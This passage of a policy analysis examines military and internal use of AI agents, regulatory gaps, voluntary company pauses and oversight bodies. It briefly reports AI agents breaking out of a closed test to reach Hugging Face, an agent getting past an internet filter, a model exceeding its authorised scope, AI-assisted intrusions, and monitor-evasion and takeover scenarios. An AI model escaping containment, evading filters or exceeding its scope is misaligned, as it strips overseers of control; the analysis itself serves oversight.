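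Pentagon rules that took effect on September 8 treat code written by AI as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must also record which models they used, so that investigators could trace a bad model's work later. The rules will be harder to follow as agents write more code, because the number of qualified reviewers will not grow as fast.

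### Targeting support

Agents that help choose targets have a more direct effect on violence. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes one such tool and continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. A person can still make the final decision, but that decision is a weaker safeguard if the tool produces options faster than the person can check them. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer needs two minutes to check an option and the tool produces one every ten seconds. The officer can check only 30 of the 360 options produced in an hour, or about 8 percent, and must either slow the tool down or trust the options that haven't been checked.

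In the scenario *AI 2027*, officials come to rely on advice from the AI system Agent-5 that nobody has time to check, before it commands any weapons. Today's military AI tools are far weaker, and nobody has shown that they pursue goals of their own, but they could create the same habit.

The Pentagon uses several suppliers of AI models. Michael wants this so that the armed forces are not stuck with a model that falls behind, but it also lets officers check models against each other. An officer with models from three companies can put the same question to each and look into any disagreement. This would not catch a flaw that all three share, but it could catch others. Officers would lose this check if a government merged the leading developers into a single project with a single best model.

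### Autonomous action

The military plan closest to the takeover scenarios is an Army effort to develop cyber agents that "must operate with minimal human oversight". Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* cites contractor documents, obtained by The Intercept, that describe the programme as mainly for offensive missions. The Army wants agents that can move through an adversary's systems on their own and avoid detection. It is not known whether a working tool exists. The Army's cyber command did not answer questions about how it would prevent unintended damage, and experts warned that such agents might pass through civilian networks on the way to a target.

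Developers and evaluators, including METR, usually look for these abilities as warning signs. An agent that behaves this way on command is different from one that does so for its own reasons. But a model trained to avoid notice in someone else's network would be harder to control if it later pursued the wrong goal, and its operators would see little of what it was doing. OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed test to reach Hugging Face, whereas a military agent's operators would deliberately send it into outside networks.

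Robots and drones are a separate matter because many can run on much simpler software than a frontier model. On September 30, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027. The command is still a proposal, and its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army nevertheless plans to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance so that units have them by the 2028 fiscal year. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports new deadlines two months after the proposal. Such machines would matter mostly by making an earlier loss of control permanent, as in *AI 2027*.

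### Chinese military use

The June memorandum claims that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, but it names no country and gives no evidence. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and the Chinese armed forces have since made AI a priority. It is much harder to establish how widely their units use agents, because researchers outside China depend mostly on procurement notices, patents and academic papers. These sources are more reliable evidence of what an army wants than of what it already has.

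Two reported cases involve American models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from institutions including the Chinese military's main research academy had adapted an early version of Llama, whose weights Meta had published, into a tool for military intelligence. There was no evidence that troops were using it. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It said the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check, and China denied involvement.

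If Anthropic is right, a foreign intelligence operation was already using AI agents in 2025 through a product that anyone could buy. A halt on American public products would have made that operation harder. It would hinder a state with its own capable models much less, and it would not recover weights that developers have already published.

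## Which rules and pauses reach internal and military use?

Most AI laws start to apply when a developer offers a model to others. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that risks arise mainly when customers use it. A developer may never sell a model that it uses to write code for the next one, so these laws may never apply to that model. Military use often falls outside them too, either because legislators exempted it or because armed forces do not sell anything to the public.

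### American state laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers more of a company's internal work than most rules do. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

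California learns only what the developer puts in the summary. Kwon and Casper point out that the state does not get the underlying test data and cannot independently check the claims. The law refers to models that a company uses "extensively" inside, but it doesn't define the word or specify which changes to a model call for a new report before the next quarter. A company can retrain an internal model every week, whereas public products usually come in numbered versions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that the law doesn't specify what information about internal models a developer should disclose.

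SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and injured nobody, so the law may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

The law has no exemption for military models, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A contract that required secrecy about an internal project could therefore override the duty to report on it. A halt on public products could also weaken the law, because its main duties depend on a developer's revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer with nothing to sell might no longer have those duties a year later, unless the government's payments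 counted as revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kwon and Casper examined the version that the governor signed in December 2025, before the state settled the final text, and found much the same treatment of internal use, with the same undefined terms. Developers would have to register and would have only 72 hours to report an incident, but employees would get no whistleblower protection. Registration gives the state a list of companies, but not of the models they run internally.

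Full nationalization would probably exempt a developer from both laws. The Supreme Court has long barred states from regulating the federal government's operations unless Congress consents. States can usually apply general laws to private federal contractors, but in 2022 the Court struck down a Washington State law that singled out federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site. A developer that stayed private and worked for the Pentagon might still have to give California its summaries, as long as its contract allowed it.

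### Europe and China

The EU AI Act may cover internal use, but lawyers disagree about how much. The act applies when a provider places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the act covers internal deployment and examines several ways it could. One is that the act also applies when people in the Union use a system's output, so it might cover a model that never leaves a data centre in Texas.

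Two exemptions could exclude some internal use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Whether Article 2(6) covers AI agents that help train the next model depends largely on whether that work counts as scientific research. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow because of its "sole purpose" condition. A general model that also helps the personnel department would fail that condition, but a company could train a separate model for research alone.

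One of the act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, suggests that a provider's own general-purpose model does not count as on the market if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company would probably argue that automated AI research fits this description. A regulator could reply that the research is essential to the company's next product, but that reply would be much weaker after a halt on public products, because there might not be a next product.

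The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a model report that describes how the developer uses the model, including to develop and oversee other models (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The report is due only when the developer places the model on the market, which can be after months of internal use. Before then, the main document is a high-level safety framework. The code's rules on serious incidents apply throughout a model's life.

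The act is much clearer about military use. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a European government moved a nationalized developer into its defence ministry, the act would no longer cover systems used only for defence, but it would still cover any that the police or a health service also used.

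China's interim measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The measures therefore don't cover a Chinese developer's internal agents or models that only the armed forces use. If the government closed a company's public products, the measures would no longer apply to any of the company's generative AI. The government can control a developer in other ways, but how it does so depends on what officials want rather than on a rule that limits them.

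### The Sanders–Casar bill

Federal bills in the United States differ widely in how far they reach inside a company. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to the copy on congress.wiki, anyone who deployed an advanced model "in interstate or foreign commerce" without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Kwon and Casper note that officials would test for scheming and loss of control, but could enforce the rules only once a company released a model. Officials could demand code and weights, but if a system were used only internally, they would have no sign of which company to ask.

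Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so the pause would cover every frontier model of the past three years.

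During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released (The Standard, 2026). The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Developers would then need a federal charter. They would also have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). Regulators would have full access to developers' systems, staff and facilities (Scripps News, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge UN*).

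The pause would stop the training of new models but let existing products stay on sale. Casar told reporters that nobody was coming to take away their ChatGPT. Some internal research could also continue, because developers do much of it through experiments well below the pause's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The pause would not stop a developer from doing a thousand runs of 10²² operations each, which together use as much computing power as one run at the threshold. Researchers could store up better methods and use them all at once when the pause ended.

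If "deploy" meant giving a model to outsiders, a company could still internally use an unreleased model that had finished training before the pause. Another part of the bill might prevent this. Casar described a ban on "AI building AI", and Roll Call lists a model's ability to modify its own functions among the "precursor characteristics" that the bill prohibits. In Stan's account of the section-by-section summary, this ability is only a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters a lot for companies whose agents already do much of their AI research.

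Under Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Neither the sponsors' one-page summary nor their press release mentions an exemption for defence or intelligence agencies. But the ban may not cover the Pentagon, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. In 2019 the Supreme Court applied this presumption to the Postal Service in a patent case. The added word "entity" might overcome the presumption, but explicitly naming federal agencies would be much safer.

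The penalties, which include loss of a charter, forfeiture of technology and up to 20 years in prison, suit companies better than the military. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That precedent is awkward because the Atomic Energy Act forbids private people to build such weapons but authorises the government to build them. A superintelligence ban modelled on that Act would allow a state project to continue.

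The end of the pause would also depend on the executive branch. A president who wanted development to resume could staff the department quickly and issue weak rules, while one who opposed AI could leave posts empty. Both versions of the bill are still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in November improves its chances of a hearing, but President Trump could still veto it. Some groups that worry about superintelligence, such as the Alliance for Secure AI, also want a more measured approach.

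### Bills written for the armed forces

Some members of Congress have tried to limit military use directly. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March 2026 that would ban AI control of nuclear launches and restrict the use of AI to monitor people in the United States, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Under the bill, the Pentagon could put key details of its notices to Congress in classified annexes. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), defines autonomous weapons to include those that an operator supervises but does not have to direct.

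The Senate's draft defence authorisation bill included similar limits in June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a requirement that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force, and a ban on using AI to track or profile individuals in the United States. Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, so limits in that bill have a better chance of becoming law than a stand-alone proposal.

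Nationalization would weaken these bills less than it would weaken any law on products, because they bind the government itself. But they limit what a military system does to people. A defence project in which thousands of agents designed their own successors could comply with every rule described here, because it would not launch a missile or profile an American.

The table compares the laws and the two broader bills.

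| Law or bill | What triggers it | Does it cover internal use? | Does it cover military use? | Would it bind a nationalized developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Size of training run and revenue | Yes, through plans and summaries | Yes, unless a federal contract conflicts | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Yes, through plans and summaries | No clear answer | Probably not |
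| EU AI Act | Market release or entry into service | Disputed | Not if the purpose is exclusively military or national security | Only for other uses |
| China's generative AI measures | Services to the public | No | No | Only for public services |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Deployment in commerce | Information requests, but no enforcement | Only if it counts as commerce | Not for internal use |
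| Sanders–Casar (bill) | Training of 10²⁵ operations or more | Yes | No stated exemption, but uncertain | Uncertain |

### When companies stop themselves

The developers halted more of their own work in 2026 than any law required. The halts had very different effects on internal use.

In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model is the product of the first and usually largest stage of training, and a company can build several finished models on it. The Sanders–Casar pause would have banned the further training as well as the release.

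OpenAI's training pauses had more effect inside the company. In August, it stopped some of the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for deployment for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful work. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

OpenAI announced a wider pause on about September 25, covering all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and all their use of tools. Five days earlier, an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. Agents need tools to write code or run experiments, so the pause stopped the kind of internal use that most concerns researchers. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident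 in its additional safeguards. By mid-November it was calling the pause temporary.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and stopped training in higher-risk environments for several weeks. The pause may well have removed dangerous tasks from training, but it did not stop the company from producing more capable models. Two of the unreleased models in METR's autumn study finished training between August and October.

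| Halt in 2026 | What stopped | What could continue | How long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Further training of the base model | From late September; still delayed in mid-November | Anyone could see that the model was not on sale |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Other research and internal use | Two weeks; the largest run waited until August 28 | OpenAI |
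| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Work with weaker models | No end date at the start | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Other training and internal use | Several weeks | Anthropic; METR studied the company in autumn |

The companies paused voluntarily, and a pause could end before the danger did because each company chose what to stop and when to start again. An outsider with a complete log of computing jobs could check most of this. OpenAI's monitoring system, Control Room, might produce such a log, but only OpenAI would have it.

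A developer's pause may not reach the armed forces either. If an agency runs a copy of a model on its own closed network, the developer cannot stop it remotely, and the June memorandum directs agencies to keep suppliers from blocking systems that personnel depend on. This would also complicate the AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Congress would have to decide whether that duty applied to copies held by the military.

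Under nationalization, officials would have the authority to pause every use at once, which no company can do. They could also classify the pause. The public knows about the pauses of 2026 because the companies announced them, whereas a secret project could end a pause early without anyone outside noticing.

### Reports on internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what developers should disclose about internal models, covering capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Developers would report how long their agents work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also explain how they tested whether a model could fool its monitors. They would report benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

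Charnock and colleagues count a model as in internal use if it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. Under the usual definition, a model would drop out of the reports on the day of its release. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore already have dropped out when it took part in the Hugging Face attack shortly after its release.

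Developers would also disclose the share of their internal inference (running models, as opposed to training them) that goes to these models. The share is useful only alongside total internal inference. If the share rises from 20 to 60 percent while the total stays the same, the models do three times as much work. If the total also doubles, they do six times as much. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such figures could reveal a company's strategy or frighten its rivals into speeding up. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors under confidentiality agreements.

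This plan depends on a regulator who does not work for the developer. After nationalization, one part of the government would send the reports to another, and officials could classify even the summaries. The reports would still help a project's leaders notice trouble, but they would help outsiders much less unless a law gave a congressional committee or an independent body the right to see them.

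### Evaluators, auditors and the Super Intelligence Force

Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that its quarterly reports leave out. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Kwon and Casper cite nuclear power as a strong precedent, since government inspectors work at the plants and have real-time access to monitoring data.

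Some evidence suggests that people with inside access find things a developer has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But access does not guarantee publication, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's autumn study showed. An embedded evaluator who has no right to publish or to stop a run can only try to persuade the company.

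A private evaluator can resign and announce that a company has withdrawn the evaluator's access, but in a classified project the same announcement could be a crime. Evaluators would also need security clearances, which the government they were criticising could revoke. Embedded evaluation could therefore formally continue after nationalization but lose much of what makes companies take it seriously.

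The White House accord, which President Trump signed on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has similar limits. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Internal controls could include restrictions on what staff and agents do with unreleased models, so the accord might cover more internal use than Executive Order 14409. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If the government owned a company, the government would presumably appoint the board that chose the auditor.

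The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits. Scripps News reports that it would also let the government step in when a model posed a catastrophic risk. The bill would oversee private developers better than the accord does, because a company could not simply withdraw. Like the accord, the bill assumes that the government and the developer are separate organisations.

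The administration's own oversight body already blurs that line. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions the president's plan to form an AI Force and appoint an AI czar. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton to lead the force, now called the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, as Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026) reports. In that job he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which reportedly uses Mythos.

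The force reportedly plans an incident reporting system that would give companies a single place to report an escape or a sabotaged experiment. Officials could then warn other developers before the same thing happened to them. But if an intelligence agency's AI agents escaped, the report would go to the person responsible for that agency, who would have to weigh the value of a warning against the risk of embarrassment and of revealing secrets. This conflict exists even without nationalization, and state ownership would extend it to every incident at the developer.

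### A minimum share for the public

The proposal in Townhall that frontier developers spend 75 percent of their compute on serving people takes a different approach. It would limit internal use without anybody having to judge a model's goals. As calculated earlier, it would cut Anthropic's research compute by about two-thirds. The cut would be sudden, but growth would gradually offset it. If a developer's serving share is *s* and its total compute grows by a factor *g* each year, research compute returns to its old level after

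*t = ln((1 − s) / 0.25) / ln(g)*

years. With *s* = 0.34 and growth of 2.5-fold a year, this takes about 13 months. Research would still have less than half the compute it would have had without the rule. Extra sales might also pay for faster growth, which would shorten the wait.

The rule would be easier to check than a model's honesty, but people could argue about what counts as serving the public. A company could sell most of its capacity to a partner that used it for AI research, or give its own staff customer accounts. Inspectors would need a definition that excluded such arrangements and a way to see how the company assigned its chips. Even an honest company might speed up research elsewhere by selling other developers more access to its best model.

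A government that closed public products would break this rule, because the share of chips serving the public would fall from the required 75 percent to zero. It might try to count its own agencies as the public. The project could then comply by using three-quarters of its chips for intelligence analysis and military planning, even if nobody outside the government used the model.

### Inspectors who work for the owner

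The United States has some experience inspecting its own dangerous projects. After private nuclear power became legal in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Critics complained that the two jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress gave civilian licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But Congress left most of the government's nuclear weapons plants outside the new regulator's authority.

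Those plants got an outside inspector only in 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its staff can enter the plants and examine records, and the board publishes most of its recommendations. The energy secretary can reject a recommendation but has to explain why. In 2018 an Energy Department order narrowed the board's access to information and facilities. Congress responded the following year by strengthening the board's legal right of access.

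A nationalized AI developer could have an inspector of this kind, and the 2018 dispute suggests that the inspector's powers should be set by a statute that the project's managers cannot rewrite. The nuclear board still cannot order a plant to shut down. When it finds a severe and imminent danger, it sends its recommendation to the president, who also decides how many weapons the country needs.
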